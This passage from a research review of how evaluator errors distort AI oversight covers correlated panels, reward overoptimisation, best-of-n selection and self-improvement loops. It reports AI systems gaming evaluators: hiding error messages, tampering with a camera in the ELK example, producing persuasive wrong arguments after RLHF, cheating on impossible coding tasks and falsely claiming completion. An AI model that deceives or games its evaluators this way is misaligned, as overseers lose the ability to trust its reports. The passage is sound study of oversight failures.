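The researchers used no real specialists and generated the ruled-out options from known answers, so the simulated experts never made a mistake. Real experts would sometimes reject the right answer, and the formula multiplies any resulting error in q by K − 1. If such mistakes lower q by one percentage point, the accuracy estimate falls by 3 points with four options and by 15 with sixteen.

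## Errors that evaluators share

When evaluators make the same mistakes, adding more of them soon stops helping.

### The limit on what a panel can do

Suppose n evaluators score the same output. Each evaluator's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

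[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the last term approaches zero but ρσ² remains. Since the average of m independent evaluators would have a variance of σ²/m, the panel is equivalent to 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) independent evaluators, which is never more than 1/ρ.

| Evaluators | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
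| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At ρ = 0.3, the first ten evaluators provide most of the benefit that any number could, so recruiting evaluators who make different errors can help more than adding similar ones. If half the panel came from a second group whose errors were unrelated to the first group's, the panel's limit would double to the equivalent of 6.7 independent evaluators. In Shi and colleagues' study, the two language models' errors had a correlation of 0.60. A large panel of models with errors that closely correlated would be equivalent to fewer than two independent models.

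The formula amounts to splitting each error into a part that all evaluators share, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to each evaluator. For any one output, the shared part acts like a bias. Over many outputs, it may raise some scores and lower others. A developer who only wants a system's average score can then reduce the effect of the shared part by testing more outputs. In training, the effect of shared errors depends on whether they follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

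### Whether training averages the errors away

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise images from datasets with added random labels. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A picture of a 7 then had the label 7 about 10.9 percent of the time and each wrong label about 9.9 percent of the time. The best network still identified more than 90 percent of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, a network reached 85 percent accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

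Training adjusts a network after each batch of images. Correct labels push the adjustments in the same direction, while random labels push them in different directions, so the effects of the random labels roughly cancel out. The network can still learn from this mix, but it needs more data. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

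The researchers also made some wrong labels more common than others, for example by favouring digits that networks easily confuse. With twenty noisy labels for each correct one, this did little extra harm until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. An optimist could infer that biased human feedback will make AI systems only slightly worse, as long as people are right more often than they make any particular mistake.

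Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A learner that predicts their ratings well enough will therefore predict their errors too, and a system that maximises those ratings will favour situations in which people wrongly give high ones. He argues that a system that did this perfectly would kill the people who rate it.

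The optimist and Yudkowsky rely on different kinds of error. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, a wrong label could depend on which digit an image showed but on nothing else about the image. People who grade AI outputs, however, react to the particular output.

Suppose evaluators misjudge 20 percent of a large set of answers. If the mistakes are random, a network with enough data learns the correct verdict for every kind of answer. Its verdicts are always right but match only 80 percent of new human labels. Suppose instead that 20 percent of the answers are fluent but contain a subtle error, and that evaluators accept all of these and judge the rest correctly. A network that can recognise such answers learns to accept them, so its verdicts match every human label but are wrong for 20 percent of the answers. A developer who compared the two networks on human labels would choose the worse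 one. Rolnick and colleagues warn that developers who train on noisy labels still need a test set that experts have checked.

The correct label has to be the most common one for each kind of output that the learner can recognise, not just overall. In Horter and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training produced a model that was almost always wrong where this condition was not met.

There is also direct evidence that training can find and reinforce a shared human error. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early attempt to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video of the hand sometimes gave it positive feedback when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. Human inconsistency can also lean in one direction, as it did in PluriHarms.

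These cases support Yudkowsky's description of human error more than his forecast. His argument is about a learner that predicts ratings perfectly and maximises them without limit, whereas developers stop training and usually penalise a model for moving far from where it started. Experiments with random labels cannot show how much protection these limits give. It would be more useful to measure how many human errors a model can predict from the output alone, and to test whether more capable models reproduce more of them.

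### Reporting the truth or predicting the evaluator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of the problem in which the AI system has the information that its evaluators lack. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted footage people like. Such a plan might involve tampering with the camera so that it shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict this footage correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations.

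The developer therefore adds a reporter, a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the training answers for scenarios that are simple enough for them to understand. Two very different reporters could do well in this training:

- A direct translator converts the AI's own picture of events into terms that people use.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the footage, and gives that as its answer.

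The translator and the simulator agree on simple scenarios. If the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe.

Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator if it can predict them. Suppose people label 10,000 scenarios and a reflection misleads them in 50. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,950. If people had instead clicked the wrong button at random in those 50 scenarios, the simulator would also have failed to match those labels and gained no advantage.

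Careful labelling can remove the simulator's advantage, but both reporters then fit the data perfectly, so the data doesn't favour the translator either. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the translator, since the AI already has to understand the situation to make its predictions, but they know of no guarantee that it would. The simulator may also be simpler and faster to compute.

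One proposal for breaking the tie is to reward reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the AI's internal state. The simulator's answers depend only on the plan and the footage, so they stay the same even when the truth differs between cases that look the same. However, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a reporter could use the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations a person would consider possible, which would make its answers more varied but no more truthful.

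The researchers wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal that had one plausible counterexample. Their argument doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce a human simulator.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who watch the same camera have the same blind spots. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, extend the logistic choice model to evaluators who see an incomplete record. Given a record o, the evaluator assigns a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of events s that might have produced it. If G(s) is the true value of those events, the record looks to her to be worth

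V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

The evaluator then chooses between two records with a probability given by the usual logistic function of the difference between their apparent values. Standard RLHF does not account for her beliefs, so it trains the system to maximise V, which is how good its behavior looks.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, installing both successfully is worth 11, and a failed attempt that appears in the log is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. We assume that a failure hidden this way is worth −5, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

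A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after installing the drivers. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, she values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The table shows the average values, assuming half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed.

| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
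| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, although showing them is better. The evaluator made no random mistakes, and a thousand evaluators with the same log and the same beliefs would produce the same result. The agent stops benefiting from hiding errors only if the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6.

Too much suspicion can also distort training. If CUDA is unlikely to install, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a very suspicious evaluator may take the resulting log as a sign of concealment. RLHF then trains the agent to make a pointless attempt to install CUDA where the evaluator can see it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, giving up real value so that people underrate the system less. They call the opposite fault deceptive inflation, improving apparent performance while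 making people overrate the system more. They proved that if the same events always leave the same record, and RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must have at least one of these faults.

A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could try to infer her values from her feedback, but in the CUDA example this isn't enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her feedback reveals only an average of the values she assigns to the two cases. A reward function that gives an enormous value to succeeding with the messages suppressed fits her feedback perfectly. When Lang and colleagues simulated this case, the learner still hid errors even though it was given the evaluator's exact beliefs. In three other cases, a learner given the beliefs chose the best action where standard RLHF had failed, though the researchers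 attribute one of those successes to luck.

People are also unlikely to have a probability in mind for every possible history of a long task. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot hand is holding the ball. The true value of an output is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. Her feedback is the same weighted sum, but over the features she believes are present.

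Suppose an evaluator cares only about accuracy and clarity. She gives 8 points to an answer she thinks has both and 3 to one she thinks is clear but inaccurate, so accuracy is worth 5 to her and clarity 3. If the developer knows that the first answer was inaccurate, he can correct its score to 3. But if she judges accuracy by clarity alone, every answer seems to her to have both or neither. The developer can then learn from her scores only that the two together are worth 8, so he can't work out what a clear but inaccurate answer is worth to her.

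Lang and Forré call a model of an evaluator's beliefs complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the true values. This is guaranteed when adding, subtracting and rescaling the combinations of features that the evaluator believes she has seen can produce every combination that really occurs. The developer still has to know what she believes and what is true of each output, and the truth is hard to find out when people cannot check the output. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a large AI model whose internal features can be translated into the evaluator's by a linear formula, but they have not tested the idea.

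### Outputs that evaluators cannot tell apart

In the CUDA example, the same log can stand for events worth 1 or −5, so any single score the evaluator gives it will be at least 3 points off for one of them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a general theory from this kind of limit.

An evaluator's partition divides all possible inputs into classes, with two inputs in the same class if she perceives them identically. Anything she works out from her perception, including a score or a verdict, must be the same for every input in a class. She can grade a test reliably only if inputs in the same class have the same acceptable replies. Otherwise, she will wrongly accept or reject some reply to at least one of those inputs.

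A panel can distinguish two inputs only if at least one member can. Suppose two evaluators read a program's source code, and the less experienced one notices nothing that the other misses. That evaluator adds nothing to what the panel can detect, but a complete novice who runs the program might. The correlation formula likewise implies that an evaluator with different weaknesses can help a panel more than a better evaluator who shares the panel's existing weaknesses.

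The theory also implies that an AI system that perceives at least the distinctions its evaluator does can behave as if it perceived fewer. Mahran concludes that a system's behavior can show that it draws a distinction, but can show that it is unable to draw one only if the system cooperates.

A strict partition poorly describes evaluators who notice a difference only occasionally. If they accept 75 percent of sound outputs and 70 percent of flawed ones, they distinguish the two weakly, but enough independent judgments would reveal the difference. The partition gives the limit of what evaluators could detect. How close a real panel comes to that limit depends on its members' accuracy and on how correlated their errors are.

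### Separating biases from preferences

Belief models require the developer to know something about how the evaluator thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone, such as the evaluator's judgments, cannot reveal both how a person thinks and what she values.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which contains all her biases and turns R into her behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two, such as one that produces the same behavior whatever the reward. Even someone who could predict everything a person would do could not rule out any reward function.

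An evaluator who always picks the longer of two answers may value length, or she may value accuracy and wrongly take length as a sign of it. She may even dislike long answers and consistently choose the one she likes less. If the last two explanations include suitable biases, all three predict the same choices, and collecting more choices cannot show which explanation is correct.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Two absurd explanations are among the simplest because they need little more than a description of the behavior itself. In one, the person wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway. In the other, she is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do what she does. Reversing both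 the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell someone who pursues her goals from someone who wants the opposite and always acts against what she wants.

These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The researchers also argued, but did not prove, that a realistic account of someone's values and biases is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

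To separate biases from preferences, a developer must add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and they cannot be learned from observation alone. One example is Boltzmann rationality, which rules out the possibility that an evaluator always acts against her wishes but treats a consistent bias towards longer outputs as a real preference. A developer could instead assume that people's answers after long study reflect their values, and estimate bias from how their quick answers differ. Horter and colleagues' method assumes that a language model can recognise cognitive biases. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share normative assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Researchers might be able to write these shared assumptions down.

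The result is less of an obstacle when a developer can check the facts without relying on the evaluator. For example, running a program can show that the evaluator was wrong to think it worked. For questions of taste or ethics, every reference label may depend on human judgment.

### Research by AI agents

Shared errors would matter a great deal if developers relied on AI agents to assess whether the next generation of AI is safe. Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that relying on agents in this way could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents did not intend to deceive anyone.

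Developers may need to estimate the probability that a new model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a hidden goal. They cannot safely let a dangerous model act freely to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how relevant each result is and how far the results depend on each other. These questions have no clear criteria for a good answer, and human judgment on them is unreliable.

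Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose that, if the theory is right, each paper halves the odds of scheming. Starting from even odds, ten papers would reduce the probability to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, and a scheming model would then have produced equally reassuring results, the probability is about 9 percent. Further papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. The overall assessment could therefore be wrong by a factor of about ninety even if every paper is sound given its stated assumptions.

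This part of the argument applies equally to human research. The claim that AI research would be worse rests on five reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Training for approval.** If developers train agents on human approval, the training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. This is the same process that favours the human simulator. Human researchers also write to convince reviewers, though probably under less pressure.
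- **Correlated mistakes.** Agents may have the same weights and training data, and the two models in Shi and colleagues' study did share many errors. But so did the human fact-checkers in the DeepMind study.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming, and a reviewer might not think to check. Unfamiliar mistakes could also be easier to catch, because the reviewer is less likely to make them too, as with the unsafe robot instructions that a model accepted and people refused.
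- **Volume.** Agents can produce more papers than people have time to review, and a larger collection can hide more connections between them. Developers could limit this by asking for fewer papers.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** People could not find the errors in such arguments at all, but this is a prediction about future research.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite error rates for models released earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29 percent of the time. These figures show that agents make serious errors, but they don't measure how agents compare with people or how many errors survive review. The researchers acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

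The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about combining evidence than as a comparison between human and AI researchers. The warning matters more in safety research because scientists are usually slow to correct mistakes. Physicists believed for decades in an invisible medium that carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. A developer who believes a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

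Several of the proposed follow-up studies would provide the missing comparison. In one, agents could continue research projects that people have already finished, so reviewers would know the right answers. The projects' results would have to be too recent to be in the agents' training data. In another, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team would try to find them with help from AI. If both studies recorded which reviewers missed which errors, researchers could estimate ρ for human and AI reviewers and calculate how many independent reviews a large panel of each is equivalent to.

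## Selecting outputs with a noisy evaluator

An evaluator whose errors cancel out on average can still mislead a developer who uses her scores to choose among outputs. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. RLHF has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods favor good answers, but also answers that the evaluator happened to overrate.

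### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a model writes 100 answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An evaluator scores them, and her errors follow the same bell curve, independently of quality. Her average score typically differs from the answers' average quality by only about 0.1.

The highest score is much less accurate. The variances of quality and error add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, so the winner's score averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score, or about 1.77. A perfect evaluator would pick an answer with an average quality of 2.51.

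More generally, let λ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, and σ the standard deviation of the error. Arbuzov gives the winner's average overestimate as

σ√(1 − λ) × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

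The formula applies both to noise and to an evaluator's lasting reactions to particular answers, but only noise is easy to detect. If the winner's extra 1.77 is noise, a second independent score will average 1.77 instead of 3.55. If the evaluator overrates that answer every time she sees it, her second score will also be too high.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality a perfect evaluator would find |
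|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In this example, choosing from more outputs always helps, though each tenfold increase helps less than the last. The gap between the selected output's score and its true quality also keeps growing.

### Light and heavy tails

The steady improvement in the table depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose that half the answers are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. An answer that scores 10 is either a good one with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The table shows how many times more likely it is to be good than bad under three distributions of error. The Laplace distribution has thicker tails than the bell curve, and Student's t with three degrees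 of freedom has even thicker tails.

| Score | Bell curve | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | about 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | practically certain to be good | 2.7 | 1.04 |

If the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve, a higher score is always better evidence that an answer is good. If they follow a Laplace distribution, higher scores stop being better evidence past some point, so at most 73 percent of the selected answers will be good. If they follow a Student's t distribution, an extreme score almost always reflects an extreme error, and such errors are almost equally common for good and bad answers. In that case, a developer who selects from enough answers will do no better than picking at random.

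Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that these three outcomes hold more generally when quality has an upper and a lower limit and the error is independent of it. If Q(u) is the average quality of answers at quantile u of the scores, the average quality of the answer chosen from N is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du

with u running from 0 to 1. As N grows, the weight N uᴺ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest scores. With 64 answers, about half of the winners come from the top 1 percent. An evaluator can therefore rank most pairs of answers correctly and still fail when a developer uses her to pick the best of many.

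A test with few answers also can't rule out a later decline. In the researchers' simulations, quality fell within 512 answers when errors followed a Student's t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With thirty degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 answers, though it must eventually fall.

Heavy tails can also make the usual safeguard in RLHF ineffective. This safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and its starting point. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer that the evaluator wrongly scores at 1,000. Training that raises this probability to 1 percent adds about 10 to the average score. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than half the divergence produced by sampling two answers each time and keeping the one with the higher score.

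Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if errors are heavy-tailed, some trained models can get arbitrarily high scores under such a penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. If errors are light-tailed, developers can achieve arbitrarily high true quality by loosening the penalty. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they consider the danger realistic for future reward sources because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications.

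### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Bell-curve errors can also make selection harmful if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed questions with definite right answers. Suppose right answers have an average score of μ_c with standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have an average of μ_w with standard deviation σ_w. The best of n scores from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer eventually catches up with the best right one. Setting the two expressions equal gives the turnover point:

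n\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

For example, suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.4. Then n\* = exp(1/0.32), or about 23. If half of all answers are right, numerical integration gives the following accuracy.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
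| 2 | 61% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 23 | 64% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Accuracy is highest at just under ten answers, so n\* is only a rough guide. Yano and colleagues describe it as the approximate point where the wrong answers catch up with the right ones, not as the best number to sample. n\* is also very sensitive to the standard deviations. If the one for wrong answers were 1.2 instead of 1.4, n\* would be about 270,000.

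The evaluator in this example scores a right answer higher than a wrong one 72 percent of the time. Gui and colleagues found a simulated case in which quality fell even though the evaluator ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

To test whether real reward models behave this way, Yano and colleagues used six of them to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of answers grew, accuracy fell in some settings. In others it levelled off or kept rising, but more slowly than it would have with a perfect evaluator.

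Gui and colleagues found declines to be rare. They examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and all the declines were in code generation. Thirty-two answers may be too few to reveal a decline that starts later. In a separate experiment with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, one reward model saw only the answers, not the questions. Accuracy was highest at 4 answers and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 256. This decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual format but masked the question, so the unfamiliar format may have mattered more than the missing information.

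A developer could respond by sampling fewer answers. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores for each question, treat the higher-scoring curve as the right answers, and stop sampling once they pass the estimated point where more samples start to lower accuracy. With the reward model that failed most often, this improved accuracy on the problems where further sampling would have reduced it. The method avoids the need for labels by assuming that right answers score higher on average. If evaluators prefer a common type of wrong answer, the method will mistake those answers for the right ones.

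### Optimising against a learned reward

Most developers select outputs with a reward model, because people cannot score thousands of answers to every question. Mistakes in the labels used to train the reward model may be random, but the errors they cause in it are fixed once training ends. Generating more answers doesn't average those errors out, and it makes it easier to find answers that the reward model overrates.

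Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this effect. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, selected or trained for high proxy scores, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, they fitted the gain with

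gold score = d(α − βd)

which peaks at d = α/(2β). The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak for different sizes.

The gold model's labels contained no random flips, so limited data and an imperfect proxy were enough to cause the decline. Label noise mattered more in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which used language models to simulate human annotators. The simulated annotators reproduced the rise and fall seen with human feedback only when the researchers added noise to their labels. A simulation with overly consistent evaluators can therefore make a training method look safer than it is. The simulated annotators often agreed with people and shared their preference for longer answers and lists, but the best training settings differed from those for human feedback. The human comparison relied on 13 crowdworkers.

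A later study, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, answers have independent bell-curve qualities with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in true quality cannot exceed

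σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

A model that stays close to its starting point can't improve much, however good the reward model is. The comparisons also limit improvement, because they provide information only about the answers they include. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of pM, the comparisons can't guide further optimisation, which risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On new prompts, the highest gain from choosing among up to 8,192 answers closely followed the square root of ln M. This curve explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation with noise-free labels, and about 95 to 96 percent when the researchers drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6 percent of them. With the noisy labels, a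 plain logarithm fitted about as well.

Because this growth is so slow, supporting stronger optimisation takes much more feedback. Ignoring constants, 500 times as many comparisons raise √(ln M) by only 40 percent. The label errors in this experiment also had no consistent direction, so the result doesn't show how far a developer can optimise when evaluators share a bias. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences.

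### When people check the optimised outputs

A wrong answer that fools a reward model does less harm if people still recognise it as wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, using the passage and a model's argument. On APPS, a set of programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared outputs from before and after RLHF without telling the evaluators which was which.

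Two versions of the question-answering model were trained, one with a general reward model based on people's choices between chatbots and the other with a reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests people wrote in a pilot study.

| | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
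|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the outputs produced after training, but 71 to 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on them. After training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When models trained on true correctness were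 wrong, they misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's training code. It cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages. The system therefore had little chance to learn correct answers and a strong incentive to sound persuasive. The code also truncated about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check.

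The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. They restored the full passages, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain most of the failure to learn, but not why accuracy fell as reward rose in the original.

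*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many developers shorten inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. They maintain that the misleading behavior was unintended.

Wen and colleagues' figures therefore show what can happen when training rewards persuasive answers without access to the facts, not how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Such training is a realistic concern for work that evaluators cannot check. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the programming experiment or the training with the task-specific reward model. We still don't know how often people would accept wrong answers from a model trained on the full passages.

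### Stricter rules for self-improvement

Selection errors can accumulate when an AI system repeatedly changes itself and keeps the changes that score best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each of up to 20 rounds, a model proposed four rewrites, tried them on a small set of questions, and replaced its current instructions if the best rewrite scored higher. The evaluator was an automatic test with known answers, so the noise came from the choice of questions. With 16 questions, one more correct answer raises the score by more than 6 percentage points.

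After the first round, most rewrites made the model worse. In the main study, the final score on 16 reused questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 reused questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In a follow-up, a newer model started from good instructions and used 16 questions. The reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

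A natural remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried three such rules with 16 questions:

- A significance test at the 5 percent level rejected so many useful changes that it gave up 7 and 12 points of real improvement on the task with the most to gain.
- Choosing a rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half left accuracy 1.6 points lower on average than simply accepting the best score.
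- A threshold based on how often rewrites had helped in a pilot study left it 2.1 points lower.

The last two differences could be due to chance, but none of the rules reliably improved complete runs. One possible reason is that instructions that won partly by luck have inflated scores. Each new rewrite has to beat such a score, so even the simplest rule becomes stricter over time.

Hu and Tang measured the gain more accurately by scoring the original and final instructions on 64 fresh questions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error was still as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred questions. Fresh questions also do not remove a bias that evaluators have on both sets of questions.

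### Several evaluators at once

Another remedy is to choose the answer with the highest average score from several evaluators, since the others may not overrate the same answer that one does. This helps less when their errors are strongly correlated, because averaging cannot remove the error they share. The table extends the example of 100 answers and assumes that each evaluator's error varies as much as true quality does.

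| Evaluators | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five, unrelated errors | 2.75 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| Five, error correlation 0.6 | 3.25 | 1.93 | 1.32 |
| Unlimited, error correlation 0.6 | 3.17 | 1.98 | 1.19 |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed this problem for panels of reward models and LLM judges. They proved that if the errors have no heavy tails, the panel overestimates the selected answer by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant offset. Here K is the number of answers, and v bounds the variance of the panel's average error, including error that its members share. Better panels reduce v, but searching over more answers increases K and can cancel the gain.

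Disagreement within a panel does not measure the error that all its evaluators share. If every evaluator adds 5 points to answers with invented references, their scores differ exactly as much as they would without that mistake. The same scores would result if invented references really made answers 5 points better. Afrin and Shihab proved that no calculation based only on the panel's scores can distinguish these cases. A developer needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks the references. If that evidence is noisy, its errors will look like an error shared by the whole panel.

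In their experiments, averaging helped modestly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and five reward models scored them. Averaging all five scores raised the share of correct answers selected by 2.8 percentage points over the average single evaluator and reduced the overestimate. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly selected more correct answers than the plain average. On the 120 test problems, the plain average selected a correct answer 10 percent of the time, although about 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct answer to choose from. The model answered only about 3 percent of questions correctly per attempt, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger systems.

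## Debate and task decomposition with a fallible judge

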